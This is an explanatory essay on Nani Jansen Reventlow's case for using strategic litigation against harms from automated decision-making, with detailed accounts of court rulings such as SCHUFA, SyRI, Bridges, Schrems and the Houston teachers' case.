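# Nani Jansen Reventlow's case for strategic litigation against algorithmic and AI harms

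## Who Nani Jansen Reventlow is and what she means by strategic litigation

Nani Jansen Reventlow is a Dutch human rights lawyer who specialises in strategic litigation. This means bringing court cases, as part of a wider campaign, to change law, policy or practice for more people than those who bring them. She founded the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), which supports such cases on digital rights in Europe, and later Systemic Justice, which helps communities use the courts against racial, social and economic injustice. Between 2019 and 2021 she applied the idea to automated decision-making, in which software, with or without machine learning, makes or heavily shapes decisions about people. She argued that much of the law needed to restrain harmful systems already exists, and that courts can enforce it if somebody brings them the right cases.

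### Career

Jansen Reventlow came to the subject from press freedom. After four years at a commercial law firm, she joined the Media Legal Defence Initiative (now Media Defence) in London in 2011, which defends journalists, bloggers and independent media, and became its legal director in 2014. According to her CV, she obtained the first judgments on freedom of expression from two regional courts, the East African Court of Justice and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Such judgments matter to people besides the journalists who won them, because lawyers in other countries of the region can cite them.

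In 2016 Nani Jansen Reventlow moved to a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she built Catalysts for Collaboration, a website of case studies and best practices. She writes on her own site that its purpose is to get digital rights activists to collaborate more and to make court cases part of their campaigns. The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), which she ran from March 2017 to December 2021, pursued the same idea by financing cases and bringing organisations in the field together to plan them.

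Jansen Reventlow started Systemic Justice in June 2021. The publication list she kept up to July 2023 has an article on government algorithms in July 2021, and the later entries are about the climate movement, disability and the legacy of empire. Most of what she has said about algorithms therefore dates from her DFF years, before the EU had an AI law. She now emphasises "community-driven litigation", in which the people affected direct the case and lawyers support them, as she explained in an interview for the Asser Institute's *[New podcast] Strategic litigation* (2025). She stepped down from Systemic Justice on 30 June 2026, after a nine-month handover to Saranel Benjamin, which Benjamin (2026) says many people at first thought too long.

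### Digital rights as ordinary human rights

Jansen Reventlow (2019) explained the DFF's motto, "digital rights are human rights", in the Godwin Lecture, an annual talk marking Dutch liberation day. Her lecture, *Digital rights are human rights. And you can defend them in court*, began with Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer who had installed Yahoo Messenger on his work computer, on his boss's instructions, to answer clients. His employer discovered that he also used it privately, against the rules, and a manager showed him a 45-page printout of his messages, some of them intimate, to his brother, his fiancée and others. The company dismissed him in August 2007. He lost in the Romanian courts but won at the European Court of Human Rights. In her account, the court held that an employer may have grounds to monitor staff messages but must do so reasonably and under certain conditions.

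That court is one of two European courts that recur in her work and are often confused. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that commits members of the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU and larger) to protect privacy, free expression, fair trial and other basic rights. People can bring complaints against a state there, normally after losing in its national courts. The Court of Justice of the EU, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and can annul EU legislation. Individuals usually reach it indirectly. A national court refers a question of EU law to it and then decides the dispute in line with the answer, which also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

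The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amending it, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

Jansen Reventlow chose Bărbulescu because of its legal basis. The Strasbourg judges mentioned the new GDPR but relied mostly on the Convention, by then 66 years old, and read its protection of correspondence as covering instant messages. Their guidelines apply to employees in every Council of Europe country, hundreds of millions of people. She said that anyone could now send a WhatsApp message at work with impunity, but this goes further than the ruling as she had described it, since an employer who meets the conditions may still monitor. She also said that the diplomats who drafted the Universal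 Declaration of Human Rights in 1947 and 1948 did not discuss Facebook, yet their principles are relevant to it. Digital rights activists who had worked through future scenarios with the DFF the year before also concluded that the existing framework had enough tools for the threats they could foresee.

She also meant the motto to broaden the idea of digital rights. People tend to use the term for privacy and free speech, but human rights treaties also cover schooling, housing, healthcare and social security. She cited the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, who had warned that governments often try out new technologies on the poor. On this view, when a benefits office refuses a claim by computer, the issue is mainly about social security, though it also involves data.

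### Why courts

Jansen Reventlow (2020) presented the argument to computer scientists in *Making Accountability Real*, at the ACM FAT* conference on fairness, accountability and transparency on 30 January 2020. She began by arguing that even excellent laws are a "paper tiger" if nobody implements them. She also said that legislatures cannot always keep up with social and technological change, so the rules gradually stop matching what companies and public bodies do.

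She thought that people should first look hard at existing laws before calling for new ones, which is the common response. Legislators often write laws in a "tech neutral" way, naming a right or a harm without specifying a device, so judges can apply them to devices the legislators never imagined. She pointed to Carpenter, in which the US Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain the location records that a mobile phone generates as it connects to cell towers. The Court based its ruling on the Fourth Amendment's old protection against unreasonable searches.

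But judges can rule only on the disputes that people bring to them. If nobody sues over a hiring algorithm, the flexibility of the law does not help the applicants the algorithm rejected. Her argument therefore depends on lawyers to bring cases and funders to pay for them.

Her European example was Malone v. United Kingdom, a 1984 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. By her account, the British authorities had tapped telephones without a law that set out with reasonable clarity what discretion they had and how they could use it. The court found a violation of the right to privacy, and the UK then adopted a law requiring a warrant to intercept communications. She added that litigants have relied on the judgment ever since in cases against surveillance in Russia, Hungary, Sweden and the UK.

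Malone supports her argument, but the court only supplied a principle. Parliament, whose failure to legislate had caused the problem, still had to create the warrant system. The US Supreme Court went further in her American example, Obergefell v. Hodges. Its 2015 ruling, which followed a long campaign in and out of court, itself opened marriage to same-sex couples across the country.

In her 2019 lecture, she said that courts can often respond to recent events, including new technology, more quickly than politicians. This part of her case is weaker, because Digital Rights Ireland, one of the main victories she cited there, took eight years. The 2020 version depends only on the point that existing law leaves judges room, which is easier to defend.

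### What makes a case strategic

Lawyers also call strategic litigation impact litigation, test case litigation or public interest litigation, and Jansen Reventlow did not dwell on the differences. In the 2020 lecture she described three features of such a case. It aims to change the law, how officials apply it or wider policy. It is intended to have an effect beyond the claimants. The third feature, which she called crucial, is that the case forms part of a larger strategy or movement, alongside advocacy, lobbying and campaigning.

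All three concern the aims of the people behind a case, so a case can change a great deal without being strategic. She describes Bărbulescu as a man's challenge to his dismissal and mentions nothing that suggests a campaign. She acknowledged that cases come before courts by chance as well as by design. Still, several of her best stories are about the effects of judgments, and we learn less from them about whether planning made the difference.

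A better illustration of the third mark comes from the Godwin Lecture. The French railway company SNCF had transported 76,000 Jews to Nazi camps, and it compensated only next of kin who still lived in France. When SNCF began bidding for contracts in the United States, relatives there lobbied several states to pass laws excluding it. When that failed, they sued. The two governments then reached a settlement in which France paid 60 million dollars into a compensation fund in exchange for an end to the lawsuits. The settlement came from the combined pressure of lobbying and litigation on a company that had contracts to lose.

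Jansen Reventlow listed five goals that a strategic case can serve:

- **Changing law or policy**, for which her example was Digital Rights Ireland.
- **Changing practice.** Teachers in Houston sued over a statistical model that rated their performance, and in the settlement the school district reportedly agreed to stop using it for personnel decisions.
- **Truth telling and transparency.** Here she had in mind lawsuits for access to the algorithms that governments use to assign judges to cases and to assess welfare needs.
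- **Setting safeguards**, as in Max Schrems's cases about data transfers to the United States.
- **Raising public awareness**, which she credited to the challenge that the British organisation Liberty brought against police facial recognition, then on appeal.

Some of these goals are easier to check than others. It is clear whether a court has annulled a law, but claimants who lose outright can still say that they raised awareness. Success is easy to check in her two most prominent European examples, Digital Rights Ireland and Schrems, and there have been further developments in both since she spoke.

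### Digital Rights Ireland since 2014

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet providers to keep data such as when and where their customers' communications took place. They had to keep it for six months to two years so that the police could use it against serious crime. Digital Rights Ireland, a non-governmental organisation, began its challenge that year. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled the directive because keeping everyone's data without distinction interfered disproportionately with the rights to privacy and data protection (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026, *Towards new EU data retention rules*).

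No common EU law has replaced it. Some member states have no retention rules at all. Others have kept or passed their own, which campaigners had to fight country by country. Belgium has lost two such laws because of Luxembourg judgments and adopted a third in 2022.

The principle has also become narrower. Writing as digital rights campaigners in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) trace the change to 2020, when the Court of Justice accepted blanket retention where a state faces a genuine threat to national security. The court also let states retain all users' internet (IP) addresses for a limited time to combat serious crime. In 2024, in a case about the French anti-piracy scheme HADOPI, it extended this to ordinary crime, provided that the IP addresses stay strictly separate from other data. Mildebrath and González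 Vidal (2026) report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that some scholars call the 2024 ruling a turnaround, others a refinement, and others a decision confined to its facts.

The dispute over Belgium's third law may settle the matter. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to find several of the law's rules incompatible with EU law. He also suggested that strict separation could justify blanket retention of all traffic and location data, which would undo much of the 2014 judgment. His opinion does not bind the court, which has not yet ruled. The European Commission has been considering a new EU-wide retention law, though in July 2026 González Vidal and Mildebrath thought its prospects uncertain.

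As Jansen Reventlow said, the case removed an EU-wide law and gave claimants in Belgium and elsewhere grounds to sue. Preserving that result has taken twelve more years of litigation, and the result is now narrower than it was.

### Schrems and the three transfer deals

Max Schrems was an Austrian law student who had asked Facebook for his data and received 1,222 pages on a CD-ROM, including items he had deleted. After Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 that American intelligence services had access to data held by companies like Facebook, Schrems complained to the data protection authority in Ireland, where Facebook has its European headquarters. EU law allowed personal data to be exported only to places with equivalent protection, and the Commission had accepted that American companies in the Safe Harbour scheme met this standard. The complaint reached the Court of Justice, which declared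 Safe Harbour invalid on 6 October 2015.

When Jansen Reventlow lectured in January 2020, Schrems's challenge to the successor deal, Privacy Shield, was still pending. He won that case too, in July 2020. He won both cases because of American surveillance laws and the lack of a judicial remedy for Europeans, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, a statement by noyb, the organisation he now chairs in an honorary capacity. In 2023 the Commission approved a third deal, the Data Privacy Framework.

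noyb calls the third deal largely a copy of the first two, but the litigation plainly produced one new element, the Data Protection Review Court. The Biden administration created it because the Court of Justice had insisted on independent redress. noyb objects that this "court" sits inside the US Justice Department and depends for its independence on an executive order that a president can revoke. The EU's General Court nevertheless upheld the framework in September 2025, rejecting a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe's appeal is pending at the Court of Justice.

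On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. This created a new ground for challenging the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, because the commission enforces the framework in the US and EU law requires independent oversight. EU and US officials said in November that the ruling does not threaten the framework, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by then. Schrems had said in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge, but he had not yet filed it.

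## The laws she proposes to use and what courts have made of them

In her January 2020 lecture, Jansen Reventlow listed existing laws that people could use against automated decision-making. She started with three provisions of the GDPR and went on to equality law, administrative law and the laws of particular industries. She said there were no good examples yet of courts working out safeguards for algorithms, so she used Carpenter, a case about phone records, instead. Six days later a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data to flag people as possible welfare fraudsters. Courts have since ruled on most of the laws she named.

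### Article 22 and the refused loan

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Jansen Reventlow hoped to use the article against software that rejects job applicants, changes credit scores or censors posts.

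The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

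If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed the claimant an explanation, because the agency had made no decision and the lender generally does not know how the agency arrives at a score. The judges closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of her credit score. To use Article 22 against the agency that calculated it, she must show that there was a decision, that it was purely automated and that it affected her significantly. After SCHUFA, the score can count as the decision, and agencies generally calculate scores by computer. The effect on her is harder to show because it depends on how the bank uses the score. In SCHUFA, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's application when the score was low. If her bank often lends to people with low scores, her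 claim is much weaker.

If she succeeds on all three points, the agency has broken the law unless an exception applies, and the agency must be able to demonstrate compliance. The CJEU called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An agency that relies on a contract or on consent must still let her put her view, contest the decision and have a person look at it. If it relies on national law, that law must contain safeguards, including sound statistical methods and measures against discrimination. The German court had serious doubts about Germany's provision, which regulates how lenders use scores but not how agencies calculate them. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to that court to decide the point.

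None of this obliges the bank to lend the claimant money, and a human reviewer may well refuse her again. The judgment matters more to the industry, because an agency whose scores largely determine who gets credit now needs one of the three exceptions to operate. The judgment came more than five years after she first complained to the regulator.

### The right to an explanation

In the next credit case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the company had to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least explain properly why it could not. The company provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had done enough. The company had told her that it gave certain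 socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and its information suggested that she was creditworthy, even though its assessment had led the operator to refuse her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, however complex the system. A formula is therefore not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

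The company had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains that a company that objects on this ground must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

Our loan applicant can now demand much of what SCHUFA refused to tell its claimant. But an expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted more: the formula, the value assigned to the woman on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months. These would have let someone check whether the company's account was true. An explanation written for a customer helps her contest her own score but reveals little about how the agency treats everyone else.

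### Data minimisation and accuracy

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. A claimant has to show that the organisation could have managed with less. Jansen Reventlow had in mind systems that use a disproportionate number of data points. Jansen Reventlow (2020) reported an early success in Sweden in *Looking Back, Looking Forward*, a blog post from two weeks after the lecture. The Swedish data protection authority had fined a municipality because a school tracked attendance with facial recognition, when a teacher could have called the register instead.

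The CJEU went further in October 2024, in another of Max Schrems's cases. It held that data minimisation prevents a company like Meta from using all the data it has collected about a person for targeted advertising without any limit on time or type of data. Credit scoring is harder to challenge on this ground, because an agency can argue that each additional item improves the prediction. SCHUFA established that national law cannot exempt automated decisions from data minimisation, but it did not settle how much data is too much for a score.

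Article 5(1)(d) requires data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This works well for a wrong address or a debt that the person has already paid. Jansen Reventlow wanted to use it more ambitiously, against false inferences that a system makes about someone from seemingly unrelated data. But a score is a probability, which makes it hard to prove false. If an agency puts a borrower's risk of default at 30 per cent and she repays every instalment, she has not proved the score wrong, since most people with that score repay.

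Neither credit-scoring judgment decided when a score counts as inaccurate. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU confirmed that people can see the data behind the score and the resulting profile, so they can at least correct the inputs. An applicant who thinks the inference is unsound would probably do better to challenge the statistical method, but she would need evidence about many other borrowers.

### Human reviewers and the Digital Omnibus

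A company can try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software proposes. Uber tried this defence against four drivers whose accounts it had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. A Dutch court rejected it for three of them because Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Jansen Reventlow was hoping for this kind of ruling when she said that litigation could clarify what effective oversight looks like.

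In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to this part of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, a company that says automation was necessary for a contract may have to answer the argument that a human could have decided just as well. Under the proposal, that argument alone would no longer be enough to defeat the company's claim. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who studied the package for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the new wording to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

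The proposed limits on access requests might do more damage to strategic litigation. Six other Uber drivers had used such requests to find out how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data. Workers who sue are often collecting evidence for an employment dispute when they make these requests, and Turki writes that under the proposal an employer could object on that ground.

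Article 22 has not changed so far. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first compromise text in the spring appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article's structure. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations with the member states cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

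### SyRI and the right to private life

The SyRI case was strategic in Jansen Reventlow's full sense. In *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal*, Blokker (2026) describes how a coalition of civil society organisations, a trade union and two well-known writers filed a freedom of information request in 2017 and sued the Dutch state in 2018, while a campaign called "Presumed Guilty" brought the issue into the media. The coalition wanted the system removed and did not seek compensation for individual victims. Philip Alston, the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief in support. He knew of no earlier human rights challenge to the use of digital tools against welfare fraud.

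The coalition relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which claimants must show that the state has interfered with their private life. The state must then show that the interference has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The Hague court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found that the SyRI legislation failed to strike a "fair balance" between that aim and the intrusion on private life.

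Secrecy was central to this finding. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people the model flagged nor the judges could check how it worked. The legislation also let officials link 17 broad categories of data. The court declared the legislation not binding. The government did not appeal, but parliament later passed a wider data-sharing law.

The coalition had also invoked the GDPR, and the court used the regulation's principles of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation to interpret Article 8. It thought that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, but it did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 or whether an exception applied. After SCHUFA, claimants could argue that a fraud score is such a decision if officials nearly always act on it. They would still have to address the fact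 that a SyRI report led to an investigation by human officials, not directly to the loss of a benefit.

The SyRI judgment did not concern the machine-learning model that the tax authorities used to select parents for audits in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though Blokker treats the two cases together. Jansen Reventlow called SyRI a landmark ruling in her February 2020 post but did not mention any support from the DFF. The news site The Correspondent connected the ruling to her motto that digital rights are human rights. The connection is fair, since the court decided the case on a human rights treaty from 1950.

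### Administrative law and other tools

Public bodies often have a duty to give reasons for their decisions. Jansen Reventlow suggested that claimants could use this duty to make officials explain what an algorithm had contributed to a decision. Italy's highest administrative court had already imposed a similar requirement in 2019, in a case about software that assigned teachers to posts far from home. It held that the program's rules must be open to the people affected and to full review by a judge.

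A French students' union had less success when it demanded the algorithms that universities used to sort applicants, a case Jansen Reventlow was following in early 2020. That April the Constitutional Council ruled that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round and say how far they had relied on algorithms, but did not have to publish the algorithms themselves.

She mentioned several other laws only briefly. Aviation law or legislation on self-driving cars can make somebody liable for harm in those industries. The Houston teachers' lawsuit got past its first stage on due process grounds, because the teachers could not check the scores that could lead to their dismissal. She also named public procurement law, which governs how authorities buy algorithmic systems, and product liability, which the EU has since extended to software.

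### Equality law and the Bridges appeal

Equality law prohibits treating people worse because of characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, disability or age. Jansen Reventlow's example is the UK Equality Act, which she hoped to use against systems run by employers and public bodies. The Act also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a rule applies to everyone but puts people with the claimant's characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

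Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won the best-known British case without having to prove discrimination. With Liberty's support, he challenged South Wales Police over cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. He lost at first instance in 2019, although the judges accepted that the cameras interfered with people's privacy. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds. It found that the legal framework violated Article 8 because it left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient as a result. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to consider how their actions may affect people with protected characteristics.

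The judges held that the police had breached the equality duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent testing, that the software did not perform worse for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, and the judges did not find that the software was biased. This is a great advantage for claimants, who need to examine only what the authority did to check the system. The remedy is correspondingly modest. Liberty wanted a ban on the technology, but the judges rejected the argument that its use on Bridges was disproportionate, and the force later resumed scanning under revised policies.

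### Individual claims and group harm

In *Naming something collective does not make it so*, Hakkarainen (2021) doubts that procedures of this kind suit algorithmic discrimination. Courts expect an individual who has noticed an injury and belongs to a legally recognised group. Algorithms sort people out of sight, into groups that keep changing and may match no legal category. Someone who is never shown a job advertisement does not know there is anything to complain about. Hakkarainen considers existing class actions insufficient and proposes that public authorities examine systems before they cause harm and that affected groups have wider rights to go to court.

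The objection is partly right. Indirect discrimination already involves comparing groups, and tribunals can handle combinations of characteristics. In a Finnish case that Hakkarainen describes, a man challenged an algorithm's refusal to give him credit and won because the algorithm had relied on a mixture of factors including his gender, age and place of residence. But these are still familiar categories. If a scoring system penalises people who have moved house twice in a year, equality law helps them only if they can connect the penalty to a protected characteristic. Article 22 is more useful to them because it does not depend on belonging to any group.

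The need for an individual claimant is easier to overcome. Trade unions sued Deliveroo in Bologna, so no rider had to sue alone. In December 2020, the court ruled against the company's algorithm for ranking riders, which gave the best shifts to those it rated most reliable and treated illness or a strike like any other absence.

The GDPR has a similar mechanism in Article 80, which Jansen Reventlow left off her 2020 list. It lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Member states may also allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. In a 2022 dispute between Meta and German consumer organisations, the CJEU confirmed that organisations using this power need not identify an affected person beforehand. This fits well with the later SCHUFA ruling that automated decisions can be unlawful even if nobody has objected. But in a member state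 that has not granted this power, an organisation still has to find someone who knows, or at least suspects, that an algorithm has harmed them.

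## Choosing cases, proving harm and deciding who leads

A badly chosen case can set a cause back, even with a usable law and a willing claimant. Jansen Reventlow warned the computer scientists about this in January 2020, using examples from campaigns unrelated to technology.

### Overreach and small steps

Her example of overreach was Baker v. Nelson, in which two men asked American courts in 1971 to recognise same-sex marriage as a constitutional right. They lost, and the US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in a single sentence the next year. A federal appeals court was still relying on that dismissal to rule against same-sex couples in 2014. Later campaigners took smaller steps, winning civil unions in Vermont and marriage in Massachusetts long before the Supreme Court decided Obergefell.

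She treated Schalk and Kopf v. Austria as a similar mistake. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention does not oblige states to let same-sex couples marry. By her account, campaigners then concentrated on lobbying, while litigators brought narrower cases about civil unions and won increasingly strong judgments. But Schalk and Kopf is a doubtful example of overreach. Although the couple lost, the court accepted for the first time that a same-sex couple can have a "family life" under the Convention, and the civil union cases built on that.

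Her example of patient litigation was the American campaign against the death penalty. In her account, lawyers first challenged the execution of juveniles and people with disabilities, then mandatory sentences, methods of execution and racial bias, and only then the punishment itself. They won, but legislators later reversed the result. In fact, the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it in 1972, and accepted some of the states' new laws in 1976. It did not bar the execution of people with intellectual disabilities until 2002, or of juveniles until 2005. Much of the narrower litigation therefore came after the challenge to the punishment itself. This history shows that narrow cases can achieve a lot, but not that they have to come first.

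A gradual strategy also takes time, and software changes quickly. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *What we support*, the Spanish group Civio fought for seven years over BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, before Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government in September 2025 to release the source code.

Defendants can also withdraw a system before a court rules on it. In 2020 two British organisations, Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, sued over a Home Office program for sorting visa applicants, which they said treated some nationalities unfairly. The Home Office agreed to shelve it. This helped the applicants but left no judgment for lawyers to cite against the next system. Small steps probably suit algorithms best when judges rule on features that later systems will share, such as secrecy or heavy reliance on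 a score. A ruling on one version's error rate may be out of date before the appeal is over.

### Finding the cases

In 2019, there were too few AI cases in Europe for anyone to plan their order carefully. Jansen Reventlow (2019) described the problem in *Lowering the threshold for strategic litigation on AI and human rights*, after a DFF strategy meeting with 48 organisations. Participants debated AI a great deal and were interested in litigating, but they brought few cases. She concluded that many litigators had difficulty identifying issues to litigate and suitable "entry points".

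The DFF's first response was a two-day meeting in Berlin that November with the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that had already held two workshops on suing over algorithms. Jansen Reventlow (2019) reported in *Litigating algorithms* that lawyers from the US, Europe and Latin America compared very different cases. One concerned a misleading display of Google search results. Another concerned an assessment algorithm that had caused people to lose their home care under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The lawyers thought their experiences were more similar than different.

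The DFF also planned two guides. One would explain litigation to activists, technologists and data scientists, who are often the first to notice a harmful system. The other would explain AI to lawyers in fields such as employment, immigration and criminal law, whose clients might have been harmed by it without lawyer or client realising. DFF legal adviser Jonathan McCully and technologist Aurum Linh launched the guides as a website in January 2021. McCully (2021) explained in *Atlas Lab* that the site had a library of articles on machine learning and litigation and a small database of court decisions.

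A third project, the Digital Freedom Fund's *A Litigation Strategy on the Digital Welfare State* (2020), came out of more than a year of conversations with organisations such as Privacy International, Foxglove and the Child Poverty Action Group. It set nine objectives, each with examples of what a case might challenge, such as compulsory online applications or systems that make claimants prove they do not owe money. It also urged litigators to address fundamental flaws in the welfare system "rather than mere technical failures". This is hard to combine with proceeding in small steps, because a technical failure is often the easiest thing to prove.

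The Child Poverty Action Group's best-known result in this area began with such a failure. Because of problems with an electronic form, a claimant had not indicated that he needed his Universal Credit backdated. In 2022 a tribunal held that claimants can ask for backdating later, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in 2024. The DFF supported the case, though it is hard to tell whether the strategy influenced it. Another goal was a precedent on what counts as automated decision-making under the GDPR. The SCHUFA ruling set one in 2023, but in a dispute about credit scoring.

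The shortage of cases had eased by the mid-2020s. *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025), the Digital Freedom Fund's review of its grants from 2018 to 2024, lists SyRI among the cases the fund supported. The fund also backed a Polish foundation that won access to details of the algorithm assigning judges to cases, a lawsuit Jansen Reventlow had mentioned in 2020 as an attempt to gain transparency. Applications rose from around 20 per funding round in 2021 and 2022 to 59 in early 2025. The fund approved 25 of the 85 full applications it received in 2024 and could have supported more with a larger budget. These figures cover digital rights generally, so they do not show how many people wanted to sue over AI, but a lack of ideas was no longer the main constraint.

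In June 2025 the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) started a new forum for AI cases, with monthly meetings and retreats. The forum's scope now includes data centres and their environmental effects, according to the DFF's *AI and Digital Infrastructure Hub*.

### The Houston teachers and the secret score

Lawyers often have to prove their case without seeing the system they are challenging. The Houston teachers based their claim on this difficulty. Their school district rated them with a statistical model called EVAAS, which compared their pupils' test results with the model's predictions. Jansen Reventlow said that the district had based 221 dismissals on the model in one year. SAS, which owned the model, treated its workings as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them from the limited material SAS made available.

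The teachers therefore had little chance of proving that particular scores were wrong. But the US Constitution requires a public employer to give staff with a protected job a fair chance to answer the case against them before dismissing them, and teachers cannot answer a score they cannot check. In May 2017 a federal judge held that the teachers' claim under this rule could go to trial. He reasoned that if a public body makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy rather than make the company reveal its secrets.

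The same judge accepted the teachers' argument about secrecy but rejected their broader attack on the model's quality. The Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the district's aim of better teaching, and even a crude measure can meet that test. The district then settled, so no court made a final ruling on either the scores or the secrecy.

Lawyers elsewhere can use this reasoning only against public bodies, because private employers in the US do not owe their staff constitutional due process. European claimants can rely on a broader right, the right to an explanation that the CJEU recognised in Dun & Bradstreet.

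### Obstacles in migration cases

Migrants usually start with much less than the Houston teachers, who had a union, knew their scores and could afford an expert. In *Climbing a Wall*, Palmiotto and Ozkul examined five attempts to challenge automated systems in migration and asylum in the UK, Germany and Greece, and interviewed people who had worked on them. They compare the work before a lawsuit to a wall. An organisation has to find out what the system does, find experts who can assess it and then find a suitable claimant or authority.

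Privacy International said that its freedom of information requests to the UK Home Office had each taken about a year or longer and were sometimes refused. It learned more about the GPS ankle tags that the Home Office puts on some migrants from the migrants' own requests for their data, which produced spreadsheets with months of recorded locations. Lawyers went through one client's spreadsheet with him, asking whether he had really been at each location, and found errors. The organisation's technologists also bought tags and tested them for several months.

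This method needs someone willing to ask for the data. Asylum seekers with undecided applications are often afraid to speak even to a journalist who promises anonymity. In Greece, the group Homo Digitalis wanted to challenge surveillance systems in reception camps but could hardly find a claimant among people who were effectively detained there and might soon face expulsion. It instead complained to the data protection authority, which fined the migration ministry €175,000 more than two years later.

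When migrants in Britain first sued over their tags, the Home Office promptly removed the tags, which ended the cases. Privacy International then complained to the data protection regulator, which issued an enforcement notice in March 2024. Article 22 of the GDPR did not help in the cases studied, because authorities maintain that a human caseworker makes the final decision.

The German case was the most successful. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF) brought claims for three refugees whose phones the asylum authority had searched by computer to check where they came from. In 2023 the Federal Administrative Court held that the authority could not do this routinely without first considering other available evidence. Palmiotto and Ozkul (2024) note in *Contesting automation* that, according to the government's own figures for 2022, 67.6 per cent of the reports from these searches were unusable.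 Their article introduces a database of fifty cases about new technology in the public sector. Civil society organisations and activists started most of the challenges the researchers found, and the people affected started very few.

*Climbing a Wall* probably understates the obstacles, because it examines organisations that managed to mount a challenge and would miss groups that gave up after the first refusal.

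### Data on race

Discrimination is also hard to prove because most European states do not record people's race. In a European Commission (2017) study, national experts commonly answered that their countries did not collect information on colour or racial origin. Someone who suspects that a fraud-detection system singles out Black claimants may therefore be unable to find out how many it has flagged.

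Jansen Reventlow does not think more data will solve racism in Europe. In a 2020 Al Jazeera article, *Data collection is not the solution for Europe's racism problem*, she warned that data collected "with the best of intentions can later be misused". The European Roma Rights Centre's *Justice Denied* quotes this warning and adds that proving racism exists is not the same as dismantling it. The Royal Society of Canada's *Data or Politics* makes the related argument that demands for race-based data can delay reforms when people have already identified the problem.

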